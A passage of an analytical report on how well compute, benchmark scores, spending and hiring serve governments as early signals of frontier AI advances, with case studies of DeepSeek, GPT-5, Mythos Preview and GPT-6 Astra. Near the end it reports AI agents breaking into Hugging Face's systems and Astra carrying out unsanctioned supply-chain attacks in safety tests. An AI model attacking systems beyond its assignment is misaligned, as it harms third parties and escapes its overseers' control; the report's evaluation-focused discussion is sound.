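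Her most memorable evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But the gap in compute is smaller than the gap in parameters, because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Llama therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, a difference well within the variation that the MIT study found between models.

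Hooker's criticism of fixed thresholds is better supported. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.8- to 6-fold a year, a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ FLOP models could need only 1.7 to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year from now, and a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would miss it. The same threshold would also cover a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶.

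Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but they defend it as an initial filter for identifying which models deserve a closer look. Capability tests would then determine what safeguards a developer needs. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training begins, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and cutting it to avoid the rules would usually make the model less capable.

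The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Hooker would allow compute to be one part of an index of risk, and she would apply extra scrutiny to the top 5% to 10% of models each year instead of setting a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other measures. The practical difference is timing, because an index that includes test scores requires a trained model. A government that wants warning before training has to rely on information it can get beforehand.

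Events since 2024 have weakened some of the arguments for compute thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That pattern is no longer reliable, since GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute, but reinforcement learning added 1% to 30% for OpenAI's early reasoning models. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but reasoning models changed that link within months.

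Hooker's broader claim that compute will matter less has held up less well so far. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that she extended it in a later essay to the "slow death of scaling". But OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's training run as its largest ever. On present evidence, a compute filter is reasonably good at identifying the developers likely to reach a new level of capability first, but poor at identifying those who reach it a year or two later.

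### Trends, dates and dangerous skills

Compute is most useful for predicting the broad trend in capability. On the Rosetta Stone scale, capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, and averaging over many models partly cancels out their individual peculiarities. An official can reasonably expect average test performance to keep rising if frontier compute keeps growing, and to rise more slowly if compute growth stalls.

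Dates are harder to predict because the pace can change. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier would take 1.8 years to gain one unit, nearly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The 95% range for the pace, 0.45 to 0.67, gives 1.5 to 2.2 years. But Ho and colleagues also found a possible break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Someone using the earlier rate would have expected a one-unit gain to take 2.8 years, about twice as long as at the later rate. Ho and colleagues think reasoning models probably explain why a forecast made in September 2024 would have been too low, though the estimated break came several months before those models appeared.

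The method can also look for a change in the pace of AI progress after the change starts. In simulations with realistic noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed, so an agency would need other evidence before acting on an alarm.

Compute is least useful for predicting specific dangerous skills, such as finding software flaws or helping someone make a pathogen. None of these studies measured such skills directly. Even on ordinary tests, the best achievable score at 10²⁴ FLOP ranged from 42% to 83% depending on the subject, and in mathematics the limit kept changing. The 2023 US order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker reports that one such model exceeded this threshold sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier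 ones. An agency that learns a developer is about to use ten times more compute has good reason to prepare tests for these skills, but it can't predict from compute alone which tests the model will pass.

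## Compute compared with benchmarks, investment and hiring as early signals

Besides compute, governments can monitor benchmark scores, investment and hiring. They can compare the four signals by how long before a release each one changes, how closely it tracks capability, how precisely it identifies a developer, how easily a company can hide or distort it, and how often new figures appear.

### Scores on a common scale

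Test scores do best on the second question, because they measure capability directly. The broadest public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the Rosetta Stone method to a growing collection of tests and models. Its units are arbitrary; Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It scores only models with results on at least four tests. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

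Each score is tied to a named developer, so the index can correct a mistaken inference from compute. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3. An American model had first passed that score in March, about four months earlier. An estimate based on Horinger's compute, at 7% of Colossus 2's, would have put the lag at 1.5 to 2.6 years.

Four months is probably too short. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of openly available models, such as Kimi K3, tune them harder for popular tests, and American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, so Horinger understates what they can use. Even so, an official who judged Chinese developers by their domestic chips would have expected a model of this quality much later.

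The index is less useful for ranking the leaders. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Epoch AI's 90% range for a recent frontier model spans about six points. The order also depends on the subject. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Software engineering is the more relevant comparison for an agency worried about AI that writes better AI. Epoch AI publishes a separate index for cyber skills, which uses tests that the general index leaves out.

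High benchmark scores don't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's operations. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models with the highest ECI scores.

### When the tests run out

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more intuitive measure of capability called the 50% time horizon. This is how long humans take to complete the software tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. The usual calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

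Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were not much harder for AI than shorter ones. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small gain in ability. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, took a much larger gain. An analyst who watched only the doubling time could mistake rapid growth in the horizon below 30 minutes for a burst of progress in ability.

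The tests also have an upper limit. METR warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add because someone has to time a person doing them, and timing one 100-hour task once would occupy an expert for two and a half weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

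Models neared the maximum score even faster on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest tests in their collection were still well beyond the best models. Less than a year later, Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by the software company Vellum. Anthropic's Opus 5 had scored 73.2%. Even a much better model could score only 2.4 points higher than Astra.

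Unlike chip counts, benchmark scores have a maximum, so the ECI adds harder tests. This makes it least certain for the most capable models, because few models do well on a new test at first, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate how hard such tests are.

Another objection is that these tests exaggerate what AI can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds much shorter horizons on real research tasks. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Part of the reason is that test designers favor tasks a computer can grade, while real work is messier. However, Naam's data comes mainly from two companies, with little if any from Anthropic, which he says has released nothing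 as detailed.

### Models that the public can't test

Public benchmark scores usually appear after a model has been trained and put on sale. A government can gain time by testing the model before its release. Anthropic let several outside evaluators, including the AI Security Institute and METR, test Fable 5.2 before its launch, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

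The delay between training and release can be long. METR examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026 and learned of three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the first model's training run ended in July, the second's in August or September, and the third's in September or October. METR published its findings on November 5, so insiders had known about the first model for at least three months. If ECI scores rise 14 points a year, three months of hidden progress is about 3.5 points, more than the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1. A ranking of released models may therefore put the leading developers in the wrong order.

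Benchmarks give real warning only if models are tested before release, and that testing depends on the developer's consent unless a law requires it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was accelerating AI development at the company. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the pace was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

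METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, so compute could not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. On that estimate, Anthropic would have sped up by only about 1.2 times without AI assistance.

If METR is right that Anthropic's models began improving faster while training compute grew at its usual rate, this is a serious problem for compute as an early signal. An agency that tracked only Anthropic's training runs would have expected the usual progress. But METR could rule out compute as the cause only because it had the compute figures. Without them, it would have seen models improving faster and had no good way to tell whether the cause was better research or bigger training runs.

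The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. The acceleration in public scores also depends on the dates chosen. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year up to Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends with Fable 5.1 in September instead, the rise is only 1.4 times as fast. Some of the acceleration was catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5.

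The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the acceleration is real because of evidence from unreleased models, but accepts that the released models alone could also be explained by one jump at Anthropic's Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 when METR added newer internal models.

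An automatic alarm might have missed even that speed-up. Ho and colleagues test for a doubling of the pace, and the possible break they found in April 2024 was an increase by a factor of 1.95, just below their threshold. METR's central estimate of 1.9 would also have fallen short. An agency using this method would do better to investigate when the pace increases by a factor of 1.5 and accept more false alarms.

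Other ways of measuring research automation are less mature. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

Experiments should be harder to game. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months apart. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A government could repeat the experiment with each new model, though one task can't represent all of AI research.

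These measures identify a developer exactly, but the developer controls most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The findings can also arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review almost four months after July 15.

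### Spending and contracts

Companies can commit money to a data center before anyone clears land for it. OpenAI's contract with TensorWave became public well before all the chips were due to run, and it identifies the tenant, which satellite images can't do. A loan for a particular building is better evidence than a funding round, because a lender normally wants to know who will pay the rent, while a developer can spend a funding round on almost anything.

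Announced dates are much weaker evidence, as delays at Khazna's Ajman site and at Fairwater showed. A contract announcement should count as a statement of intent until images show construction.

Spending totals are hard to convert into capacity because the price of compute changes. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Keeping the fleet it had at the end of 2025 would cost about $26 billion at the 2025 price of $1.70 per H100e-hour, which leaves $24 billion for new capacity. That would rent an average of 1.6 million more H100e over the year at the same price, but only 0.6 million at the $4.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX. A tripling of the budget could therefore mean anything from modest growth to a near doubling of average capacity.

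Capital spending is also a weak indicator of capability, since companies like Meta spend much of it on their core business and cloud companies buy chips for thousands of customers. Spending figures show that a company could support a large AI project, but not whether it has one.

Capital spending, Nvidia's revenue and chip counts largely track the same dollars, so a rise in all three is weaker evidence of a boom than three independent signs would be. A cloud company's capital spending becomes Nvidia's revenue, and Epoch AI bases its chip counts on that revenue. If Nvidia raised its prices by 10% and analysts didn't notice, all three series would rise with no extra computing power. Satellite images, permits and utility records give a more independent check.

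Listed companies report their spending every quarter, while private ones choose when to release figures. Epoch AI collects the available data on the revenue, funding, staff and compute of leading AI companies. Its coverage may improve if Anthropic goes ahead with its planned stock market listing, which would require it to publish regular accounts.

### Job postings and researchers

Epoch AI also archives the job postings of OpenAI and Anthropic every day, which makes hiring the most frequently updated signal of all. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the openings at four leading developers in March 2026. They learned a good deal about products and strategy:

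- OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips and Anthropic had none. Anthropic was instead hiring people to oversee data centers that outside partners would design and build.
- Anthropic was recruiting a team to build realistic settings in which models could practice long tasks, and OpenAI wanted researchers for training with simulators and self-play.
- OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, and one of the postings mentioned a camera.

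The second item comes closest to a signal about capability, because it suggests which skills a developer is training for, but it doesn't show when those skills will appear or how good they will be. Research made up only 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's, while sales and related roles had grown to 31% and 28%.

Counts of job postings are also hard to interpret. One posting can lead to ten hires or none, and a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. Companies can also keep sensitive roles off their websites. xAI advertised 27 jobs for people to label and prepare training data, while other developers mostly contract that work out or recruit for it less visibly.

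Denain and Hutcheson did not test whether earlier job postings had anticipated later releases. Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chip within months, which fits one of their findings, but a match picked out afterward is weak evidence. A proper test would have analysts predict the next releases after a past date using only the postings archived by then, and compare their accuracy with that of predictions based only on earlier release dates.

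Researchers' job changes are also visible in professional profiles and author lists. A cluster of moves could show that a company is starting a new kind of work, but outsiders can tell what skills a researcher has more easily than which project they will join. Publications have become less informative since the leading developers stopped describing their best models in detail. Outsiders have reason to wonder why one laboratory goes quiet when the rest of the field is open, but they can infer very little from further silence when all the leaders are already quiet.

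### What forecasters have missed

Governments could also rely on expert forecasts, which combine all these signals informally, but these can be wrong. According to thezvi, METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR found a speed-up of about 2 times. Naam describes the opposite mistake, in which forecasters assumed that AI would handle long real-world tasks much sooner than it has. Both accounts can be right if AI is improving quickly at well-defined tasks and more slowly at messy ones.

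Simple trend lines have a mixed record. A line through the scores of o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025 would have predicted an ECI frontier of about 166 by early September 2026, matching Astra's score. Starting the line from o1 in December 2024 instead would have given 162. An analyst in mid-2024 who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and assumed 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning, would have expected about 137 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150.

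None of these trend lines uses compute data, and the good one shows that forecasters can sometimes do without it. Compute data should help most when a trend is about to change. Ho and colleagues say that slower growth in compute could make their forecast too high and that AI-driven research could make it too low. Construction sites give early notice of slower compute growth but not of AI-driven research. Ho and colleagues did not make a second forecast that included compute data, so they did not show how much accuracy it would add.

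### Which combinations carry information

A developer whose compute keeps growing while its public releases stop deserves the most attention. Between September 2024 and June 2026, some company set a new ECI record every 53 days on average, and the longest gap was 104 days. A much longer gap while large new sites were coming online would suggest that developers were keeping their best models to themselves.

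There are more ordinary explanations. The chips may be serving customers, a training run may have failed, or the company may have delayed a model for safety reasons. Revenue data can help test the first explanation, because chips that serve paying customers should bring in more money.

A developer that keeps releasing models may still have more capable ones it hasn't released. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September 2026 while holding back models that had finished training that summer. An agency that watched only for a pause in releases would have missed them, so it would also need to ask each developer for the date and test results of its best internal model.

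If benchmark progress speeds up while training compute grows steadily, that points to better methods or to AI doing more of the research. Developers could also have tuned their models for the tests, which an agency could check with private tasks like the ones Hong used. If contract values rise much faster than capacity at the sites, the likely causes are higher prices or late construction. A falling share of research jobs alongside faster progress might be a sign of automation, but growth in sales hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic would lower that share anyway.

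The table compares the signals on the five questions.

| Signal | Warning before a release | Link to capability | Identifies the developer | Room to hide or distort | New figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and components | Months, for capacity in general | Weak | Rarely | Little for totals, more for end users | Quarterly |
| Data center construction | A year or more before the capacity opens | Weak | Often the owner, less often the tenant | Little at large sites | With each new image or permit |
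| Training compute | Usually none, unless the developer discloses a run | Good for averages, poor for one model | Yes | Large, through silence | When a model appears |
| Scores of released models | None | Strongest, until tests run out | Yes | Some, through tuning for tests | With each major release |
| Tests of unreleased models | Up to several months | Strongest, until tests run out | Yes | Large, since the developer grants access | Irregular |
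| Capital spending and contracts | Up to a year or more, but dates slip | Weak | Contracts do, spending totals don't | Large for private companies | Quarterly for listed companies |
| Job postings | Unproven | Weak | Yes | Large | Daily for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Measures of AI doing AI research | Possibly months | Shows the pace better than the level | Yes | Large, through redaction | Irregular |

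## What compute data showed before four recent advances

No one appears to have published a comparison of AI progress forecasts made with and without compute data. The next best test is to examine what an analyst could have worked out the day before each of a few past advances. The four cases here are DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models (December 2024 and January 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025), Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026).

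The analyst can use only what was public at the time, which rules out most of today's trackers. Epoch AI opened its data center hub in November 2025 and its chip sales explorer in January 2026, after the first two cases. It published its estimates of each developer's compute on September 9, 2026, six days after Astra's release.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 with a technical report on December 26, 2024. According to the report, the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

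An analyst could have checked DeepSeek's reported GPU hours in a few minutes. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU hours, so the chips must have averaged about 35% of their rated 16-bit speed, or 17% of the 8-bit speed that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both rates are plausible, so there was little reason to think DeepSeek had invented the number of hours.

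The model's quality was also roughly in line with the trend. V3 scored 75.9% on MMLU-Pro, between OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.8- to 6-fold a year, matching GPT-4 should by then have taken between a sixth and a twenty-fourth of the original compute. V3 was better than GPT-4, so its efficiency gain exceeded the slow end of that range but was still consistent with the trend.

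The size of DeepSeek's fleet was harder to establish. High-Flyer had described a cluster of 10,000 older A100 chips. In November 2024, the head of SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips, and in January his firm broke this down into roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 of the much slower H20s. That mix comes to about 24,500 H100e. V3's final run used 2,048 chips, or 8% of the estimated fleet's computing power, for about 57 days. If the estimate was right, DeepSeek could have completed a run about 19 times as large in 90 days at the same efficiency.

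DeepSeek had stated in its report that the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments. Many readers nevertheless compared it with the billions that American companies were spending, and concluded that a frontier model no longer needed much hardware. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, 2025, wiping out almost $600 billion of market value. If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of its research compute as final runs did at MiniMax and Z.ai, that compute would have cost $25 million to $45 million in total, and buying the chips would have cost far more.

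The GPU-hours were good data that people misread. Compute data did fail in a narrower way with R1, which DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further in reasoning, and R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. The extra training took about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5% of what V3 had needed, which was too little for any tracker of chips or buildings to detect. DeepSeek disclosed that figure only in September 2025. An analyst who had tried DeepSeek's preview of R1, available since November 2024, would have had two months' warning.

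President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. His remark suggests that the release surprised him, but it doesn't show what US agencies knew about the fleet.

### GPT-5

Before August 2025, anyone who extended the past trend in training compute would have expected GPT-5 to use far more than earlier GPT models. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. Hardware news also suggested a very large training run. OpenAI didn't publish its power capacity until January 2026, but Sam Altman had already promised well over a million GPUs by the end of 2025.

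The forecast would have been in the wrong direction. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5's final training run was very likely smaller than GPT-4.5's, which was released five months earlier. Epoch AI inferred this without an exact figure for either model and published it seven weeks after GPT-5 came out.

GPT-5 was nonetheless a better model than GPT-4.5. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI reported 71.4% for GPT-4.5 and 85.7% for GPT-5. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 150, three points above o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from April.

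Epoch AI explains the reversal with a rough example. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training, say $200 million and $2 million. The reasoning techniques of late 2024 made post-training so much more productive that $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match the old result at about a tenth of the cost.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the training data, the compute for experiments and the time to do so, while Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were waiting for GPT-5.

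Forecasts based only on the size of training runs had been getting less accurate for some time before this. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold in total. But most of the best models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. An agency that ranked developers by their largest run would have been tracking the wrong models.

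Total research compute was a better indicator of progress. OpenAI's projected spending on it rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so a forecaster who watched that figure would have correctly expected advances. But outsiders learned of it from leaked projections, and they couldn't have used it to predict which model would benefit.

The saving was also likely to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the example above would grow to $200 million in eight months, as much as pre-training originally cost. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that the next flagship would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

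*OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had been testing the safeguards against biological misuse on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 since May. AISI worked with OpenAI weekly and had tools that the public did not. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. OpenAI describes both partnerships as voluntary, and neither depended on compute data.

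Others in government misread GPT-5 in the opposite direction from DeepSeek. *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* says that Washington was quickly deciding that GPT-5 was a failure and that AI wouldn't improve much further. This is one blogger's impression, but the mistake is easy to make. A disappointing launch from the company with the most famous models looks like the end of scaling to anyone who doesn't know that the company had not scaled up the training run.

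### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but decided against a general release because the model's capabilities had risen so much. Instead, it offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Compute data gave reason to expect a larger training run from Anthropic. The company had indicated in early 2025 that future models would be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In October 2025, Amazon announced that nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running at Project Rainier. Those chips equal about 335,000 H100e, enough for at most 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilization, which is more than three times the estimate for Grok 4. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether it would use the site for a run of that size.

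There was no training estimate to go with this ceiling, and there still isn't a good one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable figure, only a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt of about 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall compute supply. A run of that size would have been roughly on Epoch AI's long-term trend for the largest runs, so even someone who knew the figure in advance would have had no obvious reason to expect a sudden jump.

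Anthropic's own version of the ECI shows an acceleration. The score rose from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to about 161 for Mythos Preview, as read from Anthropic's graph. At the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken six months instead of two. The size of the acceleration depends heavily on the starting point. It is 1.9-fold measured from Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold measured from Opus 4.6.

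Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details as too sensitive, so outsiders can't check that claim. But Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend line. The two models differed greatly in strength, but Anthropic had much the same computing fleet for both, so data on its total capacity could not have distinguished them.

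The cyber results were the main surprise. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports AISI's finding that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, which require a model to break into a system and find hidden text. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

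AISI's own trend in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably was a better early signal than compute. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. The new rate means almost sixfold growth a year, compared with less than threefold before. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off.

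GPT-5.5 arrived within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in a later comparison it scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The two developers had different chips and fleets of different sizes, so a ranking by compute would not have predicted a tie. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that skeptics have asked whether the alarm over Mythos was justified, since GPT-5.5 went on sale without a cyber catastrophe. That is a fair question about harm, but it doesn't change the test results.

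Britain was better prepared than most countries. AISI tested Mythos Preview before deployment, using exercises it had been making harder since 2023. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre issued international warnings after the April results. As the title suggests, defenders then had only a few months before anyone could download a comparable model.

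Public dates made the advance look more sudden than it was. Anthropic had been using an early version internally since February 24, six weeks before the announcement, according to a summary of the system card in *Claude Mythos Preview*. AISI reported in an update that a later version of the same model completed both of AISI's simulated networks, so cyber skill rose again without a new model name for a tracker to record.

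### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the best case for compute data because Epoch AI used such data to predict correctly, almost a year ahead, that OpenAI would return to larger training runs. Epoch based its forecast on two things an outsider could follow, the limits of post-training that uses little compute and the new capacity due at sites such as Stargate Abilene.

Others could see that the hardware was ready. In December 2025, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center at the time could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in a month. Three months at that rate amounts to about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. In March 2026, Altman's remark about Abilene pointed to a likely training site.

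No one published an estimate of Astra's training compute before its release. OpenAI disclosed the rough number of GPUs only at launch. Its president, Greg Brockman, declined at that time to discuss the model's size or design in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

Construction schedules could not have predicted Astra's release date. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and restarted a large run for future versions only on August 28. An analyst could have guessed that the release would come in the second half of 2026, but narrowing that down would have required foreseeing the break-in.

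Astra's improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied greatly from test to test. All rows but the last come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The last comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
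| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Security | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Attacks using recently disclosed flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| FrontierCyber | Attacks on real systems | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Some of the gains were small because scores were already near the maximum. DeepSWE had room to improve, but its score rose by little more than a point. Within cybersecurity alone, the improvement ranges from less than a tenth to sevenfold. A forecaster who knew the exact FLOP figure still could not have predicted which scores would jump.

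The overall gain is disputable too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company, combines benchmarks into an index on which Astra scores six points above Sol and level with Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's table uses an earlier version of that index, on which Astra leads Sol by 0.3 points and trails Fable 5.1 by 4.5. On the ECI, Astra scored about what a linear trend from earlier reasoning models would have predicted.

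OpenAI was the first to warn the public about Astra's cyber capabilities. On August 7, 27 days before release, it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's safety rules. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

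OpenAI promised in its August notice to work with governments and safety institutes, and AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra. OpenAI had given its own models tasks that tempted them to attack systems outside their assignment. In one set of tests, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. AISI, however, reported on September 28 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2% of simulated runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

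The tests differ, so both sets of results can be correct. But the British government learned something about the model's behavior that OpenAI's published tests had not shown, and it needed access to the model to do so. How early officials in London or Washington learned of Astra's capabilities is not public.

### Scoring the four cases

The table scores what an analyst could have inferred from public compute data before each release.

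| Case | Who would do it | When | A stronger general model | The skill that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Partly, from one firm's fleet estimate | No | Partly for V3, no for R1 | No (mathematical reasoning) |
| GPT-5 | Yes | No | Yes from total research compute, but run size pointed the wrong way | No (reasoning and coding) |
| Mythos Preview | Yes | No | Yes, but not the size of the jump | No (cyber) |
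| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Within several months | Yes | No (cyber) |

The first column makes compute data look more useful than it is. Everyone already knew that OpenAI and Anthropic were at the frontier, so DeepSeek is the only case that tests whether compute data can identify a developer that officials might have overlooked. The evidence in that case was one research firm's estimate, which many people ignored.

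These scores can't be treated as a hit rate, because all four cases are famous for advances that happened, and a warning system also has to be judged on cases where no advance followed. The table omits two models that would have been false alarms. GPT-4.5 was a very large training run, yet Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals.

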